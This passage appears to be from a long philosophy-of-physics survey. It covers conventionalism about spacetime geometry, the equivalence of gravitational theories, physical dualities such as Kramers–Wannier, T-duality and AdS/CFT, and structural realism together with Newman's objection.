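|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5R | 0.75 m | 0.55R | 4.19R | 7.6 |
| 0.9R | 0.19 m | 1.47R | 29.8R | 20.2 |
| R | 0 | infinite | infinite | – |

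On a flat surface the last column would always be 2π, or about 6.28. The inhabitants shrink along with their rulers, so they never reach the edge. The shortest path between two points, measured in ruler lengths, usually bends towards the centre because rulers are longer there. All of this matches Lobachevsky's hyperbolic geometry for a surface of constant negative curvature.

The inhabitants may therefore describe their world either as curved and infinite, or as flat and finite with something that shrinks everything near the edge. They could detect ordinary heat, because aluminium expands about twice as much as steel, so an aluminium ruler and a steel ruler that matched at the centre would not match elsewhere. To go undetected, the influence has to act equally on every material. It also has to bend light, or the inhabitants could detect it by comparing their rulers with a line of sight.

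### Reichenbach's universal forces

The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this into a general claim in 1928. Tasdan and Thébault (2023), in *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited*, quote his remark that if all materials expanded equally, nothing would distinguish a field of heat from the geometry of space. Reichenbach called influences that act on everything alike universal forces. His "theorem θ" is that we can take any geometry to be the real one, whatever geometry our instruments conform to, if we add a universal force that deforms the instruments. Mulder (2026), in *Conventionalism in general relativity?*, points out that Reichenbach did not prove this but extrapolated it from Poincaré's translations between flat space and the two kinds of space with constant curvature.

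Reichenbach proposed setting universal forces to zero by definition to get a definite answer about geometry. Under this rule, which he regarded as a convention, the disc is curved and infinite. He also applied the rule to gravity, which affects all measuring instruments alike and so, on his account, defines a single geometry.

Hilary Putnam objected that such a trade changes the meanings of words. Suppose a spring on the disc pulls back in proportion to its stretch, as the inhabitants measure it. On the flat account, the pull at r = 0.9R is proportional to the true stretch divided by 0.19. Putnam replied that this complicated quantity is just what people ordinarily mean by length. If he is right, the two accounts of the disc are one theory in two notations, and the flat account adds only a centre that nobody can locate.

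### A theorem about ordinary forces

Weatherall and Manchak (2013), in *The Geometry of Conventionality*, ask whether Reichenbach's claim holds if "force" has its usual meaning in physics. Two terms are needed. A metric gives the distances and durations between events. A connection determines which paths through spacetime count as straight, and a body on such a path, called a geodesic, is unaccelerated. Weatherall and Manchak require two things of a force:

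- It is proportional to the body's acceleration, so it vanishes exactly when the acceleration does.
- It comes from a field that turns the body's four-velocity into a force in a linear way, as the electromagnetic field does for a charge. (The four-velocity is the rate at which the body's time and position change by its own clock.)

Reichenbach defined his universal force as the difference between two metrics, and this definition fails the first requirement. Weatherall and Manchak multiply the flat metric of special relativity by (x² + ½)² to get a second metric. At x = 1/√2 the factor is 1, so the two metrics agree and Reichenbach's field is zero. But a body at rest there is accelerating according to the second metric, so the field would have to exert a force where it is zero.

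A different field does work in Newtonian physics. Newtonian clocks and rulers leave the connection open, so one can choose any connection that is compatible with them, and exactly one force field then restores the actual motions. In everyday notation it gives each body an acceleration of the form

g + v × w,

where v is the body's velocity, and g and w can vary with place and time. For example, someone on a merry-go-round can count objects that turn with it as unaccelerated, and then needs a centrifugal force and a velocity-dependent Coriolis force to explain how everything else moves. All distances stay the same, so this is a narrower freedom than the one on Poincaré's disc. What varies is which motions need a force.

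General relativity excludes torsion, so the metric fixes the connection, and changing the connection requires changing the metric too. Weatherall and Manchak consider two metrics that give light the same paths but differ by a factor that varies from place to place. They prove that no force field of the ordinary kind lets us treat the geodesics of one metric as accelerated motions relative to the other.

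A simple case shows why. Suppose that the factor is 1 at some point and grows in the x direction. By the second metric, a freely moving body at that point has an acceleration k along x, whether it is at rest or moving at 0.6 times the speed of light in either direction along y. In units where the speed of light is 1, the four-velocities (t, x, y) of the two moving bodies are (1.25, 0, 0.75) and (1.25, 0, −0.75). Their sum is 2.5 times the four-velocity of the body at rest, (1, 0, 0). A linear law must therefore give the body at rest an acceleration of (k + k)/2.5 = 0.8k, but the correct value is k. In Newtonian physics moving clocks don't run slow, so the sum would be 2 times (1, 0, 0), and the law would give the correct value, (k + k)/2 = k.

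The usual models of an expanding universe differ from flat spacetime by a factor of this kind. No ordinary force acting in that flat spacetime could reproduce the free motions of bodies in these models.

### Is this definition of force too narrow?

Weatherall and Manchak concede that a more complicated field, one that uses the four-velocity twice, always works. They think having to postulate something so unusual makes conventionalism less attractive. Rudolf Carnap had already suggested speaking of universal "effects" instead of forces, and Dürr and Ben-Menahem (2022), in *Why Reichenbach wasn't entirely wrong, and Poincaré was almost right*, similarly see nothing absurd in a universal field that isn't a force in the textbook sense. They also object that Weatherall and Manchak compare only metrics with the same light paths. *Space-time Philosophy Reconstructed via Massive Nordström Scalar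 Gravities?* (2015) argues that even the light paths can be conventional, since Reichenbach's formula also applies to the part of the metric that determines them.

Mulder replies that two claims have been confused. The stronger, which Reichenbach made, is that any geometry could replace any other. If this fails for metrics that share their light paths, it fails for metrics in general, so admitting more metrics can't rescue it. Only a looser notion of force can, and Mulder thinks Reichenbach would probably have chosen that. The weaker claim is that each geometry has at least one replacement. Many conventionalists want only this, and Mulder considers it neither proved nor refuted for relativity with ordinary forces.

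Roberts tries to close this gap with a theorem that covers metrics with different light paths. If an ordinary force field accounts for the geodesics of one metric as accelerated motions in another, then the force is zero and the two metrics have the same connection. Mulder notes that Roberts doesn't rescale the four-velocity to the second metric's clocks, so the result doesn't simply extend the earlier one.

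Roberts dismisses looser notions of force as trivial changes in the meaning of the word. Where real freedom remains, he takes it as a sign that the science is incomplete. For instance, a hidden fifth dimension is an arbitrary addition until a theory such as Kaluza–Klein theory gives it laws and connects it with electric charge. Requiring this is reasonable, but it weakens his complaint about words, because an unusual field with its own laws, of which gravity provides examples, would be more than a redefinition.

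### Newtonian gravity as a force and as curvature

In Newton's theory spacetime is flat, and gravity accelerates every body at −∇φ, where the potential φ obeys

∇²φ = 4πGρ

Here ρ is the density of matter and G is Newton's constant. Newton–Cartan theory, which the French mathematician Élie Cartan developed in the 1920s, keeps the same clocks and rulers but treats free fall as unaccelerated. A dropped stone follows a geodesic, and the ground accelerates upwards to meet it. Matter curves spacetime, and the curvature shows up in how falling bodies move relative to one another. Both theories predict that if someone drops two stones, one a metre above the other, the gap between them grows with an acceleration of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ m/s².

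However, the map from forces to curvature is many-to-one. Subtracting 5x from φ gives everything in the universe an extra acceleration of 5 m/s² along x. The equation for φ still holds, because ∇² of 5x is zero, and the distances between bodies are unaffected. One could exclude the extra term by requiring φ to vanish far away, but not if matter fills the universe evenly. The two potentials represent different situations in Newton's theory but the same situation in Newton–Cartan theory.

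Glymour concluded that Newton's theory and Newton–Cartan theory are inequivalent, and that the evidence supports Newton–Cartan theory better because it makes the same predictions while postulating less. For Weatherall, the answer depends on which maps between Newtonian models one allows. Newton's theory has more structure if the maps must preserve the flat connection and the gravitational force, but the theories are categorically equivalent if the maps may change both together, as a gauge transformation.

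Someone who takes this second option can no longer say how fast a falling stone accelerates absolutely, only how it accelerates relative to other things. As Weatherall and Meskhidze note, the background is then Maxwell spacetime, which has less structure than Galilean spacetime because it keeps an absolute standard of rotation but has none for acceleration in a straight line. This seems a small loss, since an acceleration shared equally by everything is as undetectable as van Fraassen's absolute velocity.

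### Curvature, torsion and non-metricity

Two well-known alternatives to general relativity also replace curvature, and physicists call the three theories the geometric trinity of gravity. The Earth's surface can illustrate how they differ.

If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way along the equator and back to the pole, keeping it as straight as possible, it comes back turned by 90° because of the surface's curvature. If we instead count two arrows as parallel when they make the same angle with north, an arrow kept parallel comes back unturned from any loop, so the surface is flat by this standard. But routes no longer close up, a failure called torsion. For example, starting at 60° N, a traveller who goes 1,000 km north and then 1,000 km east ends up about 280 km from one who goes east first. A third property, non-metricity, means that an arrow's length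 changes as it moves.

The compass standard depends on the choice of north. Magnetic north would give another flat standard with different torsion, although every distance on Earth would stay the same. Any such standard is also undefined at its poles.

Teleparallel gravity uses four perpendicular axes at each point of spacetime, one for time and three for space. It treats gravity as deflecting bodies from the geodesics of a flat geometry onto those of general relativity. This deflection depends quadratically on a body's four-velocity, so Mulder concludes that neither torsion nor non-metricity is an ordinary force. But teleparallel gravity has its own field equations, which makes it a more serious alternative than a universal force introduced to preserve a geometry.

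### Are the rivals equivalent to general relativity?

The philosopher Eleanor Knox argued in 2011 that general relativity and teleparallel gravity are the same theory. As Wolf and Read explain, she points out that the two actions differ only by a boundary term and that a dictionary translates curvature into torsion and back. Knox also holds that spacetime structure is whatever determines the local inertial frames, the frames in which freely falling bodies look unaccelerated. Bodies fall the same way in both theories, so she concludes that teleparallel gravity describes the curved spacetime of general relativity, but less transparently.

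Weatherall and Meskhidze accept the lack of transparency but reject the equivalence, because many different choices of axes go with one metric. One could fix this by treating all the choices as one model, as in the Newtonian case, but that leaves only the metric, which is general relativity again. Their argument assumes that the metric includes everything observable. If some kind of matter responded to the axes directly, the axes would be physical, but the theories would no longer make the same predictions.

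Wolf and Read's point about boundary conditions puts even the agreement of predictions in doubt. For example, the Lagrangians ½v² and −½xa for a free body of mass 1, where a is the acceleration, differ by the rate of change of ½xv, and both lead to a = 0. Deriving this from ½v² only requires holding the body's position fixed at the start and the end. With −½xa, varying the path also leaves a term that depends on the change in velocity at the two ends, so fixing the positions isn't enough.

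The usual action of general relativity resembles −½xa because it contains second derivatives of the metric. This makes no difference for a universe without a boundary. But to describe a black hole as seen from far away, physicists often fix the metric on a distant boundary. The teleparallel action then works without changes, while the usual action of general relativity does not. Physicists normally fix this by adding the Gibbons–Hawking–York term, which cancels the unwanted part, just as adding ½xv at the ends would for the free body. Both theories then give the same mass and entropy for the black hole. The boundary argument therefore distinguishes the two actions but hardly the theories, since physicists who use general relativity routinely add the missing term.

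Dürr and Read (2024), in *Reconsidering Conventionalism*, draw a conventionalist conclusion from cases like these. They claim only that some genuine theories with incompatible geometries fit the same facts, not that every geometry can be made to fit. In such cases, they hold, statements about geometry are neither true nor false. Their argument requires teleparallel gravity to be a distinct theory from general relativity. If its axes are real, infinitely many versions of it fit the same facts, and if they are only gauge, it becomes general relativity again.

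## Dualities in statistical physics, quantum field theory and string theory

General relativity and teleparallel gravity at least both describe a four-dimensional spacetime with gravity. Physicists have also found pairs of theories that differ in how many dimensions space has, or in whether they include gravity, and that still seem to match in every calculation. They call such a match a duality.

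### States, quantities and dynamics

Sebastian De Haro and the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield have proposed a general schema for these cases, which De Haro and Cinti (2026), in *Dualities in Physics*, apply to examples from magnets to string theory. A theory, in this schema, has a set of states, a set of quantities that take values in those states, and a dynamics, usually equations for how things change. A duality is a pair of isomorphisms, one between the two theories' states and one between their quantities. If s is a state of one theory and Q is one of its quantities, with counterparts s′ and Q′ in the other, then

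value of Q in s = value of Q′ in s′.

The maps must also respect the dynamics. Letting s evolve for an hour and then mapping it must give the same state as mapping it first and then letting it evolve for an hour.

The unitary map between wave functions and infinite lists meets these conditions. Supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that pairs every boson (such as the photon) with a fermion (such as the electron), doesn't meet them, because the partners have different spins and so the values don't match.

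The schema doesn't require Q′ to have the same name as Q or to be the same kind of thing. Momentum in one theory can correspond to something quite unlike momentum in the other. Most of what is surprising and philosophically difficult about dualities comes from this.

Proved and conjectured dualities differ in what we know about them. An approximate duality, which De Haro and Cinti call a quasi-duality, is a different kind of relation. It matches only some states and quantities, or holds only within a limited range such as low energies, so no proof could show it to be an isomorphism. According to Dawid and Franzmann, all the dualities of string theory are still conjectures, though often with strong circumstantial evidence. A conjectured duality may therefore turn out to be only approximate.

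### Kramers–Wannier duality

The Ising model is a simplified model of a magnet. In two dimensions, each point of a square grid has a spin s that is either +1 or −1, and each pair of neighbours has energy −Jss′, where J is a positive constant. Neighbours that point the same way therefore have less energy. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−energy/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so it depends on J and T only through the ratio K = J/kT. Adding up e^(−energy/kT) over all arrangements gives the partition function Z(K), from which one can derive the average energy and the heat capacity. The model does not describe motion, so the probabilities take the place of the dynamics.

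When the grid is cold, K is large and nearly all the spins point the same way. We can describe any arrangement by drawing a wall between each pair of neighbouring spins that differ. The walls form closed loops, and each unit of wall multiplies the probability by e^(−2K). Apart from a simple factor, Z(K) is therefore a sum over all patterns of closed loops, in which a pattern of total length l contributes e^(−2Kl).

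For a hot grid there is a better way to do the sum. Since ss′ is always 1 or −1,

e^(Kss′) = cosh K × (1 + ss′ tanh K).

Multiplying these brackets together for all pairs of neighbours gives one term for every set of links in the grid. If a spin appears an odd number of times in a term, the contributions from its values +1 and −1 cancel when we add up the arrangements, so only sets of links that form closed loops remain. Z is therefore again a sum over patterns of closed loops, but now a pattern of length l contributes (tanh K)^l.

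A cold grid with the value K and a hot grid with the value K* therefore give the same sum if tanh K* = e^(−2K), which is equivalent to

sinh(2K) sinh(2K*) = 1.

(On a finite grid the edges need separate treatment.) For K = 1, tanh K* is e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, so K* ≈ 0.136.

| | Cold grid | Hot grid |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0.136 |
| Temperature, in units of J/k | 1 | 7.34 |
| Spins that point in the majority direction | 99.96% | 50% |
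| Contribution of the smallest loop, of length 4 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

In the cold grid, the smallest loop is the wall around a single reversed spin, while in the hot grid it is a product of terms for four links and doesn't require any spin to be reversed. The cold grid's magnetization, the average of its spins, corresponds to a statistical quantity of the hot grid called a disorder parameter, not to the hot grid's magnetization, which is zero.

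Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier used the duality in 1941 to find the temperature at which the magnetization disappears. The free energy, −kT ln Z, has a singularity at that temperature. By the duality, a singularity at K implies another at K*, so if there is only one, K must equal K*. Then sinh(2K) = 1, which gives K = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407. Lars Onsager's exact solution of the model confirmed this value in 1944.

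### T-duality

In string theory the basic objects are tiny strings instead of particles. Superstring theories, the versions that include fermions, need ten spacetime dimensions. A common proposal is that six of these are too small to notice. Suppose one of the six is a circle of radius R.

A string can move around the circle. Its quantum wave has to fit the circumference a whole number of times, so its momentum in suitable units is n/R, where n is a whole number. A closed string can also wrap around the circle w times, like a rubber band around a tube, and the energy needed to stretch it is proportional to wR. A point particle can't wrap around anything, which is why T-duality has no counterpart in ordinary particle theories. In units where α′, the constant that fixes the string's tension, equals 1, the string's mass M as seen in the other dimensions is given by

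M² = n²/R² + w²R² + a contribution from vibrations.

M² stays the same if we exchange n and w and replace R with 1/R. The table leaves out the vibrations, which are the same on both sides.

| Circle of radius 2 | Circle of radius ½ | Contribution to M² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of momentum, no winding | No momentum, 1 unit of winding | ¼ |
| 2 units of momentum, no winding | No momentum, 2 units of winding | 1 |
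| No momentum, 1 unit of winding | 1 unit of momentum, no winding | 4 |

A duality requires all quantities to match, not only the masses. De Haro and Cinti report that they do, but their claim is about perturbative string theory, which treats the interactions between strings as small corrections. T-duality is an extrapolation when those interactions are strong.

In bosonic string theory, which has no fermions, T-duality relates two versions of the same theory with different radii, much as Kramers–Wannier duality relates two Ising models. For superstrings, it can also relate different theories, such as type IIA and type IIB, two of the five known superstring theories.

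### Elementary and composite objects

Maxwell's equations for empty space keep their form if we replace E/c with B and B with −E/c. A region with an electric field of 300 V/m and no magnetic field becomes one with no electric field and a magnetic field of one microtesla. The energy is the same in both. When electric charges are present, the equations keep their form only if there are also magnetic monopoles, which nobody has observed.

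In some quantum field theories, monopoles are solitons, stable lumps formed from the other fields. A soliton can't smooth out, just as a twist can't come out of a belt whose ends are fixed. In 1977 Claus Montonen and David Olive proposed that some of these theories have a dual description that reverses the roles, with the monopoles as elementary particles and the electrically charged particles as solitons.

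The best candidate is N = 4 supersymmetric Yang–Mills theory. Its lowest-energy particles have sixteen states: two from a gauge field like that of light, six from scalar fields and eight from fields of spin ½. Each state has a corresponding magnetic soliton with the same mass and spin. Nobody has proved that the higher-energy states match as well. If they do, whether an object is elementary depends on the description, so a realist who takes the elementary particles as the theory's ontology will get a different list from each description.

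The related N = 2 theory has a particle of spin 1 but no soliton of spin 1, so an exact duality of this kind is impossible. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten showed that an electric and a magnetic description nevertheless agree on important low-energy quantities in the range where both apply. Outside that range only one of them works. De Haro and Cinti compare such descriptions to coordinate systems that each cover part of a surface, and conclude that the theory corresponds to the whole surface. On this view, an approximate duality can connect two descriptions of one theory even though neither is complete.

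### Gravity inside, no gravity on the boundary

In 1997 Juan Maldacena conjectured a duality, now known as AdS/CFT, between a theory with gravity and a theory without it. AdS stands for anti-de Sitter spacetime, a solution of Einstein's equations with a negative cosmological constant. Its boundary is infinitely far away, but light reaches it in a finite time as measured by an observer in the middle. CFT stands for conformal field theory, a quantum field theory whose laws stay the same when everything is enlarged or reduced.

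In Maldacena's example, the theory with gravity is type IIB string theory in a spacetime that combines five-dimensional AdS with a five-dimensional sphere. The other theory is N = 4 Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions, which one can picture on the boundary of AdS. The conjecture is that the two theories have equal partition functions. Since each theory's states, quantities and dynamics can be derived from its partition function, equal partition functions would make the theories dual in De Haro and Butterfield's sense.

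It may seem impossible for a four-dimensional theory to contain everything that happens in five dimensions. The formula for distances in AdS shows where the extra dimension goes:

ds² = R²(dx² + dz²)/z².

Here x stands for the four coordinates of the boundary theory, z is the distance inwards from the boundary, and R now sets the curvature of AdS. An object that is 1 unit wide in x at z = 1 has the same physical size as one that is 2 units wide at z = 2. Moving an object deeper into the interior therefore corresponds to enlarging a pattern on the boundary, so position in the fifth dimension of one theory corresponds to size in the other.

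The strength of the interactions in the Yang–Mills theory depends on λ = g²N, where g is its coupling constant and N measures how many fields it has. Apart from constant factors,

(R/string length)⁴ = λ and string coupling = λ/N.

For example, λ = 10,000 and N = 1,000,000 give a space whose radius of curvature is about 10 string lengths and a string coupling of about 0.01. Einstein's theory is then a good approximation in the interior, but the Yang–Mills fields interact too strongly for the usual calculations. If λ is 0.01, the Yang–Mills theory is easy to work with, but the interior curves so sharply that it no longer resembles an ordinary space. So there is no value of λ at which the system can be described both as a smooth world with gravity and as a set of weakly interacting fields.

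### Rebuilding the interior

For the duality to be an isomorphism, every quantity in the interior needs a counterpart on the boundary. Physicists who look for these counterparts call their work bulk reconstruction, since "the bulk" is their name for the interior. They start with a region B of the boundary and consider surfaces in the interior that share B's edge. Among the surfaces at which

A/4G + S

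is stationary, they choose the one for which it is smallest. A is the area of the surface, G is Newton's constant (in units where ħ, c and k are 1), and S is the entropy of the matter fields between the surface and B. The part of the interior between B and this surface, together with the events that are fully determined by what happens there, is called the entanglement wedge of B. According to the reconstruction conjecture, operators in B alone represent every physical quantity in the wedge.

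Suppose the interior at one moment is a disc bounded by a circle, and divide the circle into three equal arcs. The wedge of a single arc doesn't reach the centre, but the wedge of any two arcs together contains it. A quantity at the centre therefore has a counterpart in each pair, so someone who loses one arc can still recover the quantity from the other two. Engineers protect data against damage in much the same way, and the mathematics is that of a quantum error-correcting code.

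The code covers only states in which gravity is nearly classical, and these correspond to a small part of the boundary theory's states. Inside a black hole, the map may be only approximate and can fail to preserve inner products.

### What is known about AdS/CFT

Physicists can prove parts of the match. Five-dimensional AdS has 15 independent symmetries, and so does the sphere. The Yang–Mills theory has 15 conformal symmetries and 15 more that rotate its six scalar fields into one another. Physicists have also calculated quantities on both sides, mostly ones that supersymmetry prevents from changing with λ, and found that they agree. The equality of the full partition functions remains a conjecture.

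A general proof of the duality would need definitions of both theories. De Haro and Cinti think that physicists know the basic principles of quantum field theory, even though it still lacks a rigorous general formulation, but that nobody knows the basic principles of quantum gravity. Many physicists therefore use the boundary theory to define quantum gravity in AdS. The duality then no longer relates two independently defined theories, but physicists still have to find out whether the theory they have defined behaves like gravity in the interior.

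This practice also encourages the view that the boundary theory is basic and gravity emerges from it, which is how Gary Horowitz and Joseph Polchinski described the duality. Dennis Dieks, Jeroen van Dongen and De Haro objected in 2015 that duality is symmetric, whereas emergence works in only one direction. If the duality is exact, the same argument would show that the boundary theory emerges from gravity. The objection is sound, though it doesn't apply if the duality turns out to be approximate and only the boundary theory is well defined at high energies. Even if the duality is exact, classical gravity can still emerge from quantum gravity on the same side of it.

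### A hot magnet and a cold one

De Haro and Butterfield's schema covers only the mathematics, not what it represents. De Haro and Cinti distinguish two ways of interpreting the mathematics. An internal interpretation assigns meaning only to what the duality leaves unchanged, so both theories represent the same things. An external interpretation also assigns meaning to what is specific to each theory, so the two represent different things.

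Kramers–Wannier duality normally calls for an external interpretation. A magnet at K = 1 picks up iron filings and a magnet at K = 0.136 doesn't, and a thermometer can also distinguish them. The two descriptions match exactly in their mathematics but aren't empirically equivalent, so they fail the first check. Physicists apply AdS/CFT in a similar way to strange metals, in which the electrons interact very strongly. They use an electrically charged black hole in AdS to calculate properties of these metals, and experiments have detected some of these properties. The calculation's success gives little reason to believe that the metal contains a black hole.

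Weatherall (2019), in *Equivalence and Duality in Electromagnetism*, argues that even electric–magnetic duals make different predictions. An electron at rest accelerates in an electric field of 300 V/m, but not in the one-microtesla magnetic field that replaces it under the duality. A box with a display showing the electric and magnetic fields inside it would also distinguish the two situations. Weatherall concludes that dualities are not in general theoretical equivalences.

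The natural reply is that the duality should also turn the electron into a monopole and replace the parts of the box accordingly, so that the display shows the same numbers in both cases. Weatherall grants that this reply has merit but thinks it conflicts with the ordinary test of whether two theories differ, which asks if someone could build a device to tell them apart. Weatherall's conclusion seems right for electromagnetism in our world, where people already know which fields push electrons and have electrons to test them with. The conclusion is less convincing for a theory that must also describe the box.

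### Nothing outside the universe

We distinguished the hot magnet from the cold one with a thermometer and iron filings, which aren't part of the Ising model. If a theory describes the whole universe, every instrument is one of the theory's own states, and a duality maps the instrument along with what it measures.

In 1989, Robert Brandenberger and Cumrun Vafa described how T-duality would affect a measurement of the small circle's radius. Suppose experimenters send a pulse around the circle and time its return. They will make the pulse from the lightest states, because these need the least energy. The lightest states have momentum if the radius is 2 and winding if it is ½. In both cases the pulse returns after 4π ≈ 12.6 units of time, and the experimenters conclude that the radius is 2. With much more energy they could use the heavier states, and they would then conclude in both cases that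 the radius is ½.

Nick Huggett used this thought experiment in 2017 to argue that the space strings move through in string theory is not physical space. The radius in the theory can be 2 or ½ with no observable difference, so a definite radius can't be a physical fact. De Haro and Cinti restate the conclusion more cautiously. In their view, the two descriptions share the extra dimension's existence and possibly its topology, but not its size. Dual descriptions don't always share a topology, however, because a related duality called mirror symmetry connects small dimensions with different topologies.

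The radius does, however, make an observable difference, unlike absolute velocity in Newton's mechanics. For a string with one unit of momentum and no winding, the momentum contributes ¼ to M² if the radius is 2 and 1/9 if the radius is 3, and experimenters could measure the difference. Only the distinction between a radius and its inverse has no observable effect.

The argument about the whole universe establishes that the duals are empirically equivalent, but someone can still deny that they are theoretically equivalent and maintain that the circle really has one of the two sizes, though nobody can find out which. The usual response, as with Newton's absolute velocity, is to treat the distinction as surplus structure. For the circle, this response has additional support because nobody has an independent way to fix what "momentum" refers to in a dimension that nobody has seen. The magnets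 are different because people had learned to use the words "hot" and "cold" before they had a theory.

At present this argument is only conditional. String theory has no complete formulation, and our universe appears to have a positive cosmological constant, so it isn't an AdS spacetime.

### When are duals one theory?

Dean Rickles wrote in 2011 that two theories are dual roughly when they determine the same physics, including all physical predictions. Baptiste Le Bihan and James Read defined duality in 2018 as a map between the solutions of two theories that connects only empirically equivalent solutions. The hot and cold magnets aren't duals by either definition. De Haro and Butterfield's definition is more useful because it separates the mathematical match from the agreement about observations, and the magnets show that the match can occur without the agreement.

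Rickles and Keizo Matsubara have both argued that the many dualities of string theory undermine ordinary realism. If five superstring theories posit different objects but make the same predictions, their success can't support belief in any one set of objects. Dawid and Franzmann nevertheless count Rickles, Matsubara and Huggett among the philosophers who hope to save a form of realism by believing only in what all the duals share.

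Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen are stricter. They think nobody should treat two duals as the same theory until someone has explained what single ontology they both describe. M-theory, an unfinished theory proposed to underlie all five superstring theories, might eventually provide one, they think. Dawid and Franzmann reply that string theorists don't impose this condition, and speak of one theory with two representations if the duals make exactly the same predictions and cover the same part of the world.

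De Haro and Cinti require both a duality and an internal interpretation that gives corresponding states and quantities the same meaning. De Haro adds that the two theories must describe the same things, not just two collections of things with the same structure. The position and momentum forms of quantum mechanics clearly meet these requirements, and the hot and cold magnets, as normally interpreted, don't. Most other cases fall in between. For Maxwell's theory in empty space, De Haro and Cinti combine the two fields into a single complex field, E/c + iB. The duality then only multiplies this field by −i, and in a world without charges one could regard the choice of which part to call electric as a convention. Nobody has yet given a comparable account of AdS/CFT. Such an account would have to describe the world without settling whether the world has gravity or how many dimensions it has.

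## Stating what equivalent theories have in common

The last of the five checks is to state what the two theories share. This is easy for two coordinate systems on a plane but much harder when one theory contains gravity and the other doesn't. The best-known advice to realists is to believe in the structure the theories share, but this advice was originally about successive theories, not equivalent ones.

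### Fresnel's equations without the ether

In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, and worked out how much of it a glass surface reflects. Suppose the vibration is parallel to the surface and has size 1 in the incoming ray, R in the reflected ray and T inside the glass. The ray arrives at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues through the glass at an angle r. Fresnel assumed that the ether doesn't slip at the surface and that the light loses no energy there:

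1 + R = T

(1 − R²) cos i = nT² cos r.

Here n is the refractive index of the glass, and Fresnel took the ether to be n² times as dense in glass as in air. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

R = (cos i − n cos r)/(cos i + n cos r).

For n = 1.5 and i = 60°, r is about 35.3° and R is about −0.42, so the glass reflects R², or about 18%, of this light.

Maxwell's theory contains no elastic solid. The electric field vibrates instead, and the glass has a stronger electrical response rather than a denser ether. The field must still match at the surface, and the light still loses no energy, so the same two equations follow and the answer is again 18%.

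John Worrall based his structural realism on this case in 1989. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), he wanted to respect two opposing arguments. The no-miracles argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. The other is that many successful theories, including Fresnel's, relied on things that don't exist according to later theories, so ours may well do the same. Worrall proposed believing a theory's mathematical structure but not its account of what has that structure. He wrote that in the move from Fresnel to Maxwell, "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content."

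Stathis Psillos holds that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Worrall thinks this misses the point, and he seems right, because an elastic solid and Maxwell's field behave very differently whatever we call them. But the case is unusual in that Fresnel's equations passed unchanged into Maxwell's theory. Newton's law of gravity, for example, survives in general relativity only as an approximation.

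Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories aren't empirically equivalent either, since Maxwell's also predicts radio waves. Later evidence showed which parts of Fresnel's theory to keep. There will never be such evidence for two equivalent theories, so a structural realist can rely only on the map between them.

### Is structure all we know, or all there is?

Worrall's position is usually read as epistemic structural realism. On this view the world contains unobserved objects with natures of their own, but we can know only how they are related. Worrall traced the idea to Poincaré, who wrote of true relations between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes."

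In 1998 James Ladyman proposed an ontic version of structural realism, which he and Steven French later developed. On their view, relations are basic, and there are no hidden objects with unknowable natures underneath. Structure includes both the patterns in what happens and what would happen in other circumstances. For example, Newton used tidal forces to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. That explanation survives in general relativity, along with its implications for moons in other orbits.

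French and Ladyman's argument from underdetermination concerns particles of the same kind. Two coins can land in four ways, so they show one head and one tail half the time. Two photons that can each be in either of two states have only three arrangements, so if these are equally likely, the photons are in different states a third of the time. One explanation is that photons are individuals, like coins, but are never in the joint states where it would matter which photon is which. Another is that photons aren't individuals, so there is no fact about which is which. Quantum mechanics works equally well with either explanation. French and Ladyman conclude that realists who can't say whether their basic objects are individuals should stop treating objects as basic and believe in the structure common to both accounts.

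This resembles the argument against absolute velocity, but it is weaker because dropping absolute velocity left bodies and the distances between them, whereas dropping objects leaves relations with nothing obvious to relate. Norton's reasoning also suggests the less drastic response of keeping the photons but dropping their individual identities, if those identities play no role in the theory.

### Newman's objection

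In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the unobserved world. Suppose that, according to some theory, there are three unobservable particles, and a is heavier than b, b is heavier than c, and a is heavier than c. A strict structuralist claims only that there are three things and some relation R, not necessarily "heavier than", which holds from the first to the second, from the second to the third, from the first to the third, and in no other case.

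In standard logic a relation is any set of ordered pairs. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself. Each pair can be in the set or not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations. Six of them have the required pattern, one for each order in which we can list three things. The claim is therefore true of any three things, even three particles of equal mass, so all we learn from it about the world is how many things there are.

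The problem affects whole theories. To state only a theory's structure, philosophers replace each of its theoretical terms with "some property" or "some relation". The result is called the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. In 1985 William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman pointed out that a theory's Ramsey sentence is automatically true if the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true, and the world contains the right number of objects. So if theories have no content beyond their Ramsey sentences, empirically equivalent theories are also theoretically equivalent. Strict empiricists accept this conclusion, but structural realism was supposed to avoid it.

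Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence has only empirical content and argue that this is still enough for a form of realism. But it is then hard to say what they believe that an empiricist doesn't.

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi would keep terms that apply to both observable and unobservable things. If "heavier than" means the same for particles as for bags of sugar, the claim is false if the three particles have equal mass. But then we know more than structure. The method also doesn't help with terms that have no everyday use, such as "spin". Demopoulos denies that the method gives the Ramsey sentence any content beyond the observations and the number of objects.

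Another reply is to exclude arbitrary sets of pairs. Chakravartty (2016), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, identifies structures with relations between causal properties, which dispose things to interact in particular ways. This rules out the teaspoon, but it requires knowing which properties are causal, and structure alone doesn't reveal that. For Newton's and Lagrange's mechanics, the dispute is about whether forces are causal.

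Ladyman and Don Ross reject the assumption that a relation is nothing more than a set of pairs, so they have to explain what more it is. Their explanation appeals to what could or must happen, which many empiricists think we know no better than the hidden objects.

### Building a common core

Common-core realists believe what two dual theories share, and they take this shared content to keep its physical meaning. If both theories have a quantity that represents energy, the common core includes energy, not just "some quantity". Newman's objection therefore doesn't apply directly to their view.

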